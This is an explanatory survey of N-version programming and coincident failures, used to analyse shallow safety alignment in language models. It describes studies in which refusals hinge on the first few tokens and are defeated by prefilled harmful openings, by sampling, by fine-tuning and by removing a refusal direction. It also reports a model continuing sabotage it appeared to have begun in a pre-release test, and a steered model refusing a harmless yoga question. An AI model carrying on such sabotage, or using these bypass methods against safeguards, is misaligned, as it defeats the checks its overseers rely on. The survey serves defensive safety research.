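Adding more versions helps only on inputs that most programs get right. Where more than half of all programs fail, a larger group is more likely to produce a wrong majority, so these inputs limit how far adding versions can reduce the failure rate. Even without such inputs, one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples needs seventeen versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion when difficulty varies, compared with five if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee invented the distributions of difficulty for their examples because nobody had measured one.

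Their result is also an average over all possible pairs. A particular pair can do much better or much worse than that, and version 24 did much better when paired with the nine versions from Virginia.

### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team draws on the same pool of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must use different ones. Inputs that are hard under method A may then be easy under method B, so each method has its own difficulty function:

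P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance can be negative, unlike a variance, the joint failure rate can be lower than the product rule predicts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses the same formula for a pair of AI models, one that writes code and one that checks it.

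In the numerical example, suppose that each method has its own 1% of hard inputs. If these do not overlap, the two programs never fail together. If half of them overlap, the programs fail together on one input in 20,000, which is fifty times the one-in-a-million rate expected if they failed independently. To match that rate, the two methods could share only 1% of their hard inputs. Forced diversity can therefore do better than independence, but only if the inputs that are hard for one method are rarely hard for the other.

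Bishop and colleagues observed both effects in programs that teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote for a reactor protection system. Some pairs of faults caused joint failures far more often than chance would predict, and others far less often. In the second group, one program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other's always a wrong 0. Only one of those answers could be wrong at any moment, so the two programs could not fail together.

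Forcing diversity has drawbacks besides the price of a second program. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) contrasts two aircraft makers. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, though the aircraft's certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps to catch errors in the requirements, which would otherwise reach every version.

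### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Hiring several teams is expensive, but AI coding agents can write dozens of versions cheaply. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it use tools and revise its work. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the original launch specification. Ron and colleagues combined 23 models, five such software systems and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which made one attempt. Forty-eight programs passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

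| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | 115 |
| z | 100.5 | 29.2 |
| Average failures of a voting group of three | about 37 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but their programs also failed together more often than independence predicts. Joint failures were 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986. The last row suggests that the agents' programs were nonetheless less diverse, since voting cut their average number of failures by a factor of only three, compared with 19 for the students' programs. The lower ratio of joint failures is misleading because one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts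 for about 85 of the 115 joint failures that independence predicts.

The main mistake in the other programs involved two of the fifteen conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent did not prevent this. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

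Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful, and their data support a limited version of that claim. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, against 10,469 for the worst program. Voting protected well against picking one bad program, but it could not correct an error that two of the three shared.

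Reusing the launch problem also brings back Bishop's concern about masking. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) avoid relying on one task by using 224 programming problems, with twelve models and five languages. After they discarded programs that failed three basic tests, 88% of the rest passed every remaining test. Voting among five programs raised this to 91%, an improvement 44% as large as independent failures would have given. Failures coincided more strongly on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, as the difficulty model would suggest.

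Mixing models helped more than changing the language, and rewording the instructions hardly mattered. Groups of five programs from a single model achieved only 24% of the possible improvement, but they were still right more often than mixed groups, 94% of the time against 91%. This is probably because stronger models supplied more of the programs that survived the first screening, and the quality of the programs mattered more here than their diversity.

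### When an opponent chooses the input

The test inputs in these experiments were not chosen to defeat the programs, as an attacker's would be. *Reliability and Security* (2004), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reports the security researcher Crispin Cowan's view that redundancy can deal with random faults, but flaws that attackers exploit need other protections. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that probability is a valid tool for security as well as reliability. They show that some basic results from reliability apply to security designs, and discuss what independence between layers of defence contributes.

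In the difficulty model, θ(x) describes how programs respond to an input, but the average failure rate also depends on how often each input occurs, and an attacker controls that. In the earlier example, an attacker who can recognise the hard inputs uses only those. Each program then fails 10% of the time instead of 0.1%, and both fail together 1% of the time instead of 0.01%. The attacker needs about ten attempts on average to find an input that defeats one program, and about a hundred to find one that defeats both. Adding the second program therefore makes the search ten times longer, whereas the product rule would have suggested a thousand times.

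Once an attacker has found an input that defeats both programs, a low probability of joint failure no longer offers protection, because that input will work every time until someone changes the programs. Versions 3 and 19 in the 1986 experiment failed together on one of the million inputs, about as often as independence predicts. That would be an excellent result against accidental hazards, but an attacker needs only one input. Cowan's warning therefore applies to treating a measured failure rate as a guarantee. Diversity is still useful, because two programs with fewer shared weaknesses take longer to defeat.

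### What another version is worth

The engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary programs and a vote would usually be a better buy than one excellent program. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) tested this reasoning on existing data. As the worst programs were removed from the 1986 set one by one, the advantage of voting over a single program ranged from 7-fold to 92-fold. It tended to grow as the remaining programs improved, whereas in the NASA set it tended to shrink. The same twenty NASA programs gave a twofold advantage under one set of simulated sensor failures and a 64-fold advantage under another.

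Voting helped on average in every one of these cases, but a buyer could not have predicted from the number of versions whether it would help by a factor of two or 64. That depends on how often the versions fail together, which has to be measured under conditions like those they will face. For the most critical systems this is impractical. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before testers saw a failure. Safeguards around language models fail far more often than that, so researchers can count their joint failures and check whether some harmful requests are hard for all of them.

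## Llama-2 and Gemma: refusals settled in the first few tokens

Every token in a reply comes from the same set of weights, unlike separately written programs, which can at least contain different mistakes. A model can therefore recover from a bad opening only if training taught it to. Qi and colleagues, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, investigated this in a June 2024 preprint, presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with about seven billion weights each, which is small by present standards. They chose these models because they considered their safety training the closest to that of leading commercial models at the time.

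### Giving a base model the first words of a refusal

The models first responded to 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI, which covers eleven kinds of misuse. Aligned Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful. None of aligned Llama-2's replies and 2.1% of aligned Gemma's were harmful, compared with 68.6% for base Llama-2 and 85.4% for base Gemma.

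Without changing the weights, the researchers then began the base models' replies with a refusal prefix and let the models write the rest.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2 base, harmful replies | Gemma base, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

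Starting the reply with "I cannot" prevented about three quarters of the Llama-2 base model's harmful replies and nine tenths of the Gemma base model's. The longest opening phrase prevented 97% for Llama-2 and 99% for Gemma. This fits ordinary prose, in which people who write that they cannot do something seldom do it in the next sentence.

Base models tend to continue whichever kind of reply they are given, whether a refusal or a harmful answer. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave base versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 the openings of refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests. For both kinds of reply, the probability of the next token in the prepared text rose sharply after the first few positions and stayed high.

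The scoring was lenient, since a reply that earned a 4 counted as harmless. The table therefore shows how rarely the worst replies occurred, but little about how good the refusals were. It also shows only that training *could* produce most of its effect by changing a few opening tokens. To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues had to look inside the replies.

### Measuring depth, position by position

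For this they needed harmful answers that neither model had written. They generated one for each of the 330 instructions with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards through fine-tuning. For an instruction x and its harmful answer y, the gap between the aligned and base models at position k is

D(k) = KL( P_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ),

which the researchers compared across positions.

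At k = 1 the answer has not begun, so D(1) measures how differently the two models would begin it. At k = 20 the models have already been given nineteen tokens of a harmful answer, so D(20) is large only if training changed how the model continues from there. If the test had used the aligned model's own refusals instead of harmful answers, a small gap at later positions would have meant little, because a base model also continues a refusal once it has begun.

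Because the divergence peaked in the first few tokens, the aligned model predicted the later tokens of a harmful answer much as the base model did, and the base model tends to continue such an answer once it has begun. Developers who use reinforcement learning usually penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Qi and colleagues therefore describe safety training as having used most of its KL "budget" on the first few tokens.

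KL divergence doesn't show whether training made refusal more or less likely, as they also point out. If the base model is evenly split between continuing a harmful answer and refusing, training that moves it to 90% refusal gives a divergence of 0.37, and so does training that moves it to 90% continuation.

The measure also doesn't separate safety from style. Qi and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who found that the differences between base and aligned models shrink over the course of a reply even when safety is not at issue. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) looked at the tokens to which a Llama-3.1 base model gave more probability than an aligned Llama-3 model did. The most common were mostly punctuation and formatting. Some of the early peak may therefore reflect a standard style of opening replies.

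Averaging over many answers can also hide protection. An aligned model might reach one token in every harmful answer where it would very probably start refusing, with a divergence of 1 at that token. If the location of that token varied evenly across 100 positions, the average divergence at each position would be only 0.01, and the plot would look flat even though the model nearly always recovered.

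The counts of harmful replies rule this out for Llama-2 and Gemma. The aligned models often complied when a reply already began like a harmful answer, and the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over half. For Llama-2 it levelled off below 60%, so training probably had some effect at later positions. But a continuation that went off topic would also have counted as harmless.

### A first token with probability zero

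Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Let h be a harmful reply to the request x and h₁ its first token. The probability of the whole reply is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Suppose training sets the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives this reply in ordinary use. But the model computes next-token probabilities after any text, including text it would not have written. If h₁ is present for some other reason, the rest of the harmful reply follows with certainty.

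Ordinary testing can miss the difference, as a less extreme example shows. Suppose model A opens a reply badly 0.1% of the time and gives a harmful answer in 90% of those cases, while model B opens badly 3% of the time and gives a harmful answer in 3% of those cases. Both give harmful replies 0.09% of the time, and someone who looked only at openings would rate B thirty times worse. But if something forces a bad opening, A's rate of harmful replies rises to 90% and B's to 3%.

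Model B has two layers, each of which stops 97% of what reaches it. Model A has a very good first layer and almost nothing behind it, so its opening is a single point of failure. Llama-2 was closer to Model A. Its refusals could run to hundreds of tokens, but the first few determined that it would refuse, and most of the rest only continued the refusal.

Lyu and colleagues define the idea formally using two positions in the reply, t₁ and t₂. The aligned model's probabilities are close to those of the safety-training data up to t₁ and close to the base model's after t₂. A harmful opening longer than t₂ should then lead to a harmful continuation. The definition sets no upper limit on t₂, so training that reached 200 tokens into a reply would still count as shallow if its effect vanished after that. Depth is therefore better treated as a length than as a property a model has or lacks.

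### One weakness behind several

By 2024 researchers knew several ways to defeat safety training, and Qi and colleagues argue that shallow alignment helps explain many of them. Some attacks interfere directly with the first words of the reply. Others search for an input that makes the model likely to start by agreeing to the request. This search usually targets only the opening, which is enough if nothing protects the later tokens.

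A third kind of attack needs only repeated sampling, with no clever input. If a model opens badly 2% of the time, the chance of at least one bad opening in 50 independent replies is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Nearly all of those openings would lead to harm with model A, but few would with model B. Further training on a small amount of harmful data can also undo the safeguard, and it too changes the first few positions most.

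A reliability engineer would say that these methods share a coupling factor. Blocking one method leaves the others open, but protecting later token positions could weaken them all. Qi and colleagues add that shallow alignment does not explain every vulnerability. For instance, a model may fail to recognise that a request is harmful, in which case making refusals deeper would not help.

Lyu and colleagues found that a short stretch of harmful text could redirect a reply even after a long refusal. The early tokens provide most of the protection, but a reply can still go wrong at any later point where the tokens provide none.

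### Models released since

The pattern holds in many newer models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested later versions of Llama and Gemma, along with Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark when they wrote the whole reply themselves. When the reply already contained 25 tokens of a harmful answer, refusal rates fell below 10%, including for gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer harmful openings than the other models did, but after 100 tokens it refused less than a quarter of the time.

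Zhang and colleagues detected refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for stock phrases, so they would have missed any that came later or were unusually worded. This probably lowers the measured refusal rates a little, but it is unlikely to explain the whole collapse, because stock phrases were so common in the models' ordinary refusals. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 100 requests from the same benchmark and also found that harmful replies became more frequent as the harmful opening grew longer.

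Direct comparisons of base and aligned models are rarer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* found fewer of the tokens it counted later in the reply, and treats this as agreeing with the KL result. However, its base model came from Llama-3.1 and its aligned model from Llama-3, so some of the difference could come from the change of release.

*A2D* (2025) repeated the KL measurement on diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of a reply in any order over a series of steps. The divergence was high in the early steps and then decayed, whichever order the model used. Shallow alignment thus occurs even when the first tokens a model fills in are not the first words of the reply. It seems to depend on the step at which a token is filled in.

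*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the weights most involved in harmful replies sharply cut harmful output in aligned models, with little damage to other abilities. Base models showed a worse trade-off. Safety training had apparently concentrated the mechanism for harmful replies in a more compact set of weights. It had therefore changed more inside the network than refusal prefixes alone would suggest, even if those changes did little to stop a harmful answer that had already begun.

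### Models that reason before replying

Many current models write out their reasoning, called thinking, before they reply. This could give them thousands of tokens in which to reconsider, instead of a few. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four openly released reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and found that they made little use of this opportunity.

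The first test used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the network's internal state at the first token of thinking whether the final reply would be a refusal. Given one request that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The text of the first token predicted very little. The signal appeared as the model neared the end of the request, before it had written anything.

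Next they tested whether thinking could change the outcome. They sampled eight passages of thinking for each request, cut each off at 20% of its length and at later points, and generated eight final replies from every cut. They measured agreement with 4q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of the eight replies that refuse. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. At the 20% mark, the average was already below 0.2 for every model. If just one reply differs from the other seven, the value is 0.44, so all eight must have agreed in more than half of the cases.

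Turning thinking off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it changed the outcome, no model refused both more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. In 15% to 34% of thinking passages, the text swung between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. This looked like deliberation, but most of the swings had no significant effect on the reply.

As Ri and colleagues acknowledge, deciding early is not a fault when the request is clearly harmful or harmless. A probe also can't show that the network acts on the information it detects. The experiment that cut the thinking short is stronger evidence, because it measures what the model does next. It suggests that long thinking adds far less protection than its length implies. All four models were of moderate size, and the study doesn't show whether much larger ones behave the same way.

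*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in reasoning models with weak safety training. A probe's refusal score stayed high throughout the thinking, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the reply. Models with better safety training, including some from the Phi and Qwen3 families, showed little or no drop. Cutting the thinking short made the models with weak safety training refuse more often.

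The two probes measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding of an early decision. Ri and colleagues trained theirs on each model's own eventual choices. Yin and colleagues trained theirs on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so a high score could partly mean that the model had detected a harmful request. If so, the weaker models detected the harm and complied anyway. In either case, the outcome depends heavily on a short stretch of tokens at the start or end of the thinking.

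### Frontier models and new training methods

Outsiders cannot compare the largest commercial models with their base versions, so the evidence for these models comes from related tests. Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 included conversations in which an automated investigator had written harmful earlier turns in the model's voice. These turns influenced Mythos 5 more easily than they did Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.8, and about as easily as they did the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also reported a minor regression of this kind in Claude Sonnet 5.

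The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 on work it appeared to have already begun sabotaging. The model actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for two versions of Opus. Mythos 5 did not sabotage the work in separate tests where no sabotage had begun. All the models could tell the tests from real use when asked, so the rates are limited evidence of how they behave in deployment.

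 In absolute terms, these rates are far below those of the small open models, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

Since Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic has also generally prevented outside users from writing the beginning of a reply for the model to complete, which is the most direct way to control the opening. This restriction is part of the service around the model and does not change how the model itself behaves after a bad start. Developers who release weights openly cannot impose this restriction, because anyone who runs the model controls the text it continues.

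Two training methods from late 2026 show that the early peak in divergence can be avoided. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a reasoning model for safety and reports that its divergence from the base model stays high throughout the thinking and the reply on harmful requests, but low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request before it decides. Its divergence from a model of the same design without safety training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the token that records the decision, and then fades.

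The peak moves in the second profile, but this does not extend the protection to the end of the reply. If something altered the decision token, the positions after it might offer as little resistance as Llama-2's later positions. A KL plot alone cannot show whether they would.

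## Why safety training changes the first tokens most

Safety training changes the first tokens of a reply most, though developers did not intend this. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on every token of an example refusal, and reinforcement learning scores whole replies, so either could change the model at any position. Proposed explanations involve the training examples, how reinforcement learning assigns credit to tokens, and what the base model can do before safety training.

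### What the examples leave out

People who write example answers to dangerous requests refuse straight away. Qi and colleagues point out that nobody would naturally write a reply that starts to explain a burglary and then declines to go on, so such replies hardly ever appear in the examples a model learns to imitate. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) found that words such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" consistently appeared within the first few tokens of the safe answers in its training data, and attributed models' difficulty in refusing later in a reply to this bias. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) checked 256 examples from another team's safety dataset and found that most of those containing a refusal opened with it and then gave the reason.

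In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern in data that pair a better answer with a worse one, where what distinguishes the better answer often lies in its early tokens.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies, so the habits of human writers matter less. But once the model opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, training almost never penalises what it would write after a harmful opening.

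Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this into a theorem about gradients. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that training makes to the weights. Let h be the expected harm of the finished reply, given the tokens so far. Young proves that a position contributes to the gradient only to the extent that the choice of token there changes h. If the model chooses between two tokens, a with probability q and b with probability 1 − q, the pull on a's score is

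q(1 − q)(h_a − h_b).

Suppose a model at the start of training refuses half the time, and expected harm is 0.1 after a refusal and 0.9 after agreement. The pull at the opening is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. Later in a reply that began by agreeing, suppose the model has a 1% chance of switching to a refusal, which again cuts expected harm to 0.1. The pull there is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.8, but only half of all replies get that far, so it averages about 0.004 across all replies. Once training has raised the refusal rate at the opening to 99.9%, only one reply in a thousand gets that far, and the average later pull falls to about 0.000008.

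If the first few tokens fully determine whether a reply is harmful, the gradient at every later position is exactly zero. Young calls the last position that matters the harm horizon. Developers also penalise drift from the base model, so changing the model's output beyond the horizon increases the penalty without reducing harm. Shallow alignment is then optimal for the developers' training objective, and training longer would not deepen it.

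Base Llama-2 still gave some harmful replies after "I cannot", so a real opening does not fully determine whether the reply is harmful, and the later gradients in such a model would be small instead of zero. The theorem also assumes that the model writes the whole reply itself. Young shows that penalising the model for failing to recover from openings that someone else supplied would create a gradient at later positions.

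### What the base model can already predict

Lyu and colleagues start from the base model's tendency to continue whatever kind of reply it has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. In their formal version, after some position the base model gives each next token of the training answer a probability above 1 − ε, for some small ε. They show that training can barely change the model at these later positions.

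The network first gives each token v a score z_v, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), where the sum runs over every token u.

A small change in one token's score raises that token's probability at a rate of p_v(1 − p_v) and lowers every other token's at a rate of p_u p_v. Put all these rates in a square table A, and measure its size ‖A‖ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The table is symmetric, and its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes) lie between 0 and 1. Squaring such numbers cannot increase their sum. The squared eigenvalues add up to ‖A‖² and the eigenvalues themselves to the sum of the table's diagonal, so

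‖A‖² ≤ Σ p_v(1 − p_v) = 1 − Σ p_v².

One token has a probability above 1 − ε and contributes more than (1 − ε)² to the last sum. Therefore

‖A‖² < 1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε² < 2ε.

The weights affect the probabilities only through the logits. If C is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the weights, the chain rule gives

size of the gradient of p ≤ C × ‖A‖ < C√(2ε).

If the base model gives one next token a probability of 99%, ε is 0.01 and the limit is 0.14C. At 99.99%, the limit is 0.014C. Supervised fine-tuning uses the logarithm of the probability, which divides the limit by 1 − ε and hardly changes it.

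The explanation from data is harder to apply to direct preference optimisation, because each training pair includes a harmful answer and the model learns to make all of it less likely. The bound still applies, since the base model can also easily predict the later tokens of a harmful answer. The method also multiplies each update by a factor that starts at one half and shrinks as the model comes to favour the refusal. A large change at the opening can be enough to shrink this factor, after which the pair has little further effect on the model.

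Every update may slightly reduce the base model's confidence, so Lyu and colleagues also bound how fast ε can grow. With invented values of 0.01 for the initial ε, 0.001 for the size of each update and 1 for both constants in their formula, ε is at most 0.03 after 100 updates but could be as high as 0.65 after 1,000. The proof therefore covers only training that moves the weights a short distance.

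A larger difficulty is that real models' next-token predictions are much less certain. For base Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, the measured probabilities settled at around 0.5. Then ε is 0.5 and the limit is C, which is uninformative because ‖A‖ is below 1 for any set of probabilities. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption, but argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, in which many wordings would do equally well.

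The softer version is plausible if consistency means continuing the same kind of reply. After a long refusal opening, base Llama-2 nearly always kept refusing, even though it could predict each exact word only about half the time. Training on the later words of a refusal would then mostly adjust the wording and teach the model little about what to do forty tokens into a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues measured gradients directly, though for training that removes safety rather than adding it. When they trained aligned Llama-2 on 100 harmful answers, the loss (the error that training reduces) and the gradient were both much larger at the first few positions than later. The model was already likely to continue a harmful answer once it had begun, so training mainly had to teach it to begin one.

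### Incomplete learning

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (AAAI 2026) places more emphasis on position itself. Every later prediction depends on the early tokens, so the weights that handle those tokens receive corrections from many predictions at once, whereas a late token contributes little beyond its own. The paper also argues that gradients weaken as the preceding text grows longer, an effect it calls signal decay. Safety training would then change the opening fully and later positions only in part.

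Signal decay was a well-known problem in older recurrent networks, where information had to pass through every intermediate position. It is less convincing as an explanation for the transformers behind current language models, which can read any earlier token directly. If signal decay were the cause, a model would also learn little from a late token, even a surprising one. On Lyu and colleagues' account, it would learn a lot from a surprising token at any position. Training on refusals that follow a harmful opening favours their account, because those refusals are surprising and the model does learn them.

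The paper looks for where learning is incomplete by counting base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. When a harmful reply was under way, there were about 45 at each of the first three positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards. For harmless requests, the counts were 30 and 25. The paper attributes the early base-favoured tokens to a conflict between the base model's preferences and the new training, and the later ones to training that was too weak.

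These causes can't be told apart from the number of base-favoured tokens alone. Probabilities add up to 1, so whenever training raises the probability of some tokens it must lower the probability of others, and every token whose probability falls is base-favoured. Even a model that refused with certainty at every position would have many base-favoured tokens.

An experiment with Llama-3.1 gives better evidence. At each step, the researchers lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred more than the safety-trained model did, in proportion to the difference. After a harmful opening of four tokens, the rate of harmful replies fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and eight of nine other test scores moved by less than 1.5 points. Because the adjustment only magnifies differences that training had already made, safety training must have made safe tokens more likely at later positions, but not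 by enough to change the outcome.

### Concentration inside the network

Safety may also be concentrated in a small part of the network. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) propose that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose whether to fulfil or refuse a request, and that a few components are enough to make this choice. They sorted the network's units, roughly its individual neurons, into those critical for safety, critical for usefulness, serving both, or redundant. About 1.3% to 1.4% were safety-critical. The paper's final version, presented at ICLR in 2026, reports that a model keeps its safety better through later training if developers hold some of these units fixed.

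Other studies found that safety depends on a small part of the model. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) removed less than 3% of an aligned Llama-2 model, chosen for its importance to safety. The model lost much of its safety but remained useful. *Tripwire* (2026) cites work in which removing under 0.6% of the neurons in a layer of the network was enough. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies select and count different things.

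*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) switched off the components most important for reasoning, found that models still refused harmful requests, and concluded that refusal is a shallow habit. The result shows that refusal can work without those components, but the remaining parts might still recognise harm well. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) looked at alignment in general and concluded, more moderately, that superficial knowledge makes up a large part of what training adds, but that reasoning and the use of context matter too.

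The most concentrated component anyone has proposed is a single direction. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The list can be treated as a point in space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) calculated the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones. They repeated this at every layer and at several positions just before the reply, then kept the direction that affected refusal most.

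In 13 openly released chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the activations stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might be dangerous. These interventions are stronger evidence that the direction controls refusal than a probe that only predicts refusals.

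The effect of removing the direction depended on the model and its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's words. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 with seven billion weights complied with 79.9% once the direction was removed, but with only 22.6% when it also had its default system prompt. For a Qwen model of the same size, the system prompt made almost no difference. The prompt seems to have given Llama-2 a partial second layer of defence, though anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

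Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven categories of refusal and found that they had different directions but shared a substantial component. Removing that component suppressed refusals of many kinds. *Tripwire* conjectures that safety neurons both detect harm and trigger the refusal, which would give the mechanism at least two parts that could fail.

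The refusal direction also helps explain why the first token matters. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) studied models that accept speech. In one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 recorded refusals opened with "I'm", while none of 180 compliant answers began with "I". The model gave 60 of those compliant answers only because the researchers had removed the direction. Removing random directions had almost no effect on the first token. The opening is therefore largely determined by an internal state that forms before the reply begins.

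### Many positions, one component

A model could learn to refuse at any point in a reply and still use the same internal component each time. Its defence would then be deep across the reply but shallow inside the network, with that component as a single point of failure.

Xie and colleagues tested the two kinds of depth separately. They gave Llama-3 several kinds of further safety training and measured how often each version complied with harmful requests, first after a harmful opening and then with its refusal direction removed. They recalculated the direction for each version.

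| Further training of Llama-3 | Harmful replies after a harmful opening | Harmful replies with the refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Refusals with the direction randomly removed | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both of the last two | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Training on harmful openings taught the model to recover from them, but its refusals still depended on one direction. Randomly removing that direction during training taught the model to refuse without it, but the model rarely recovered from a harmful opening. Llama-3 needed both kinds of training to gain both abilities.

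Internal depth was harder to achieve in Llama-2. After both kinds of training, the model gave no harmful replies when given a harmful opening, but with the direction removed, 36.9% of its replies were still harmful, down from 90.4% before.

Only someone with access to a network's activations or weights can remove a direction outright, so a company can prevent this by keeping its model on its own servers. But Arditi and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both found that some inputs designed to defeat safety training also weaken the refusal direction. A user who can only type a request may therefore still be able to interfere with the component that every position depends on.

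## Training a model to return to refusal after a bad start

If safety training hardly changes a model's behaviour at later tokens because its examples never cover them, developers can write examples that do. They can take the beginnings of harmful answers, follow each with a refusal, and train the model to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse.

Many attacks work by keeping the model from opening with a refusal, so training it to return to refusal later might weaken several of them. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) add in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that a model may recognise harm more easily once part of the answer exists. A disguised request can look harmless until the answer spells out what it was asking for.

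### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues tried this on the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2. They collected 256 harmful requests and paired each with a refusal from the chat model and a harmful answer from a copy whose safeguards they had removed by further training. A recovery example consists of the request, the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and then the refusal, which begins abruptly, often in the middle of a sentence from the harmful answer.

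Half of the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise the researchers drew it at random from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's usefulness, they mixed in harmless instructions, paired with the answers the model already gave to them. Let x be a harmful request, h its harmful answer and r the refusal, and let x′ and y′ be a harmless instruction and its answer. Training then minimises

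L = α × E[−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(y′ | x′)],

where E is the average over the examples and the random values of k. The quantity −log P is a penalty that is zero when the model gives the desired text a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. The first term therefore pushes the model towards refusing after a bad start, and the second keeps its harmless answers as they were. The researchers set α to 0.2 by using 16 safety examples for every 64 harmless ones.

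The penalty covers only the refusal, so the model never practises writing the harmful tokens that come before it.

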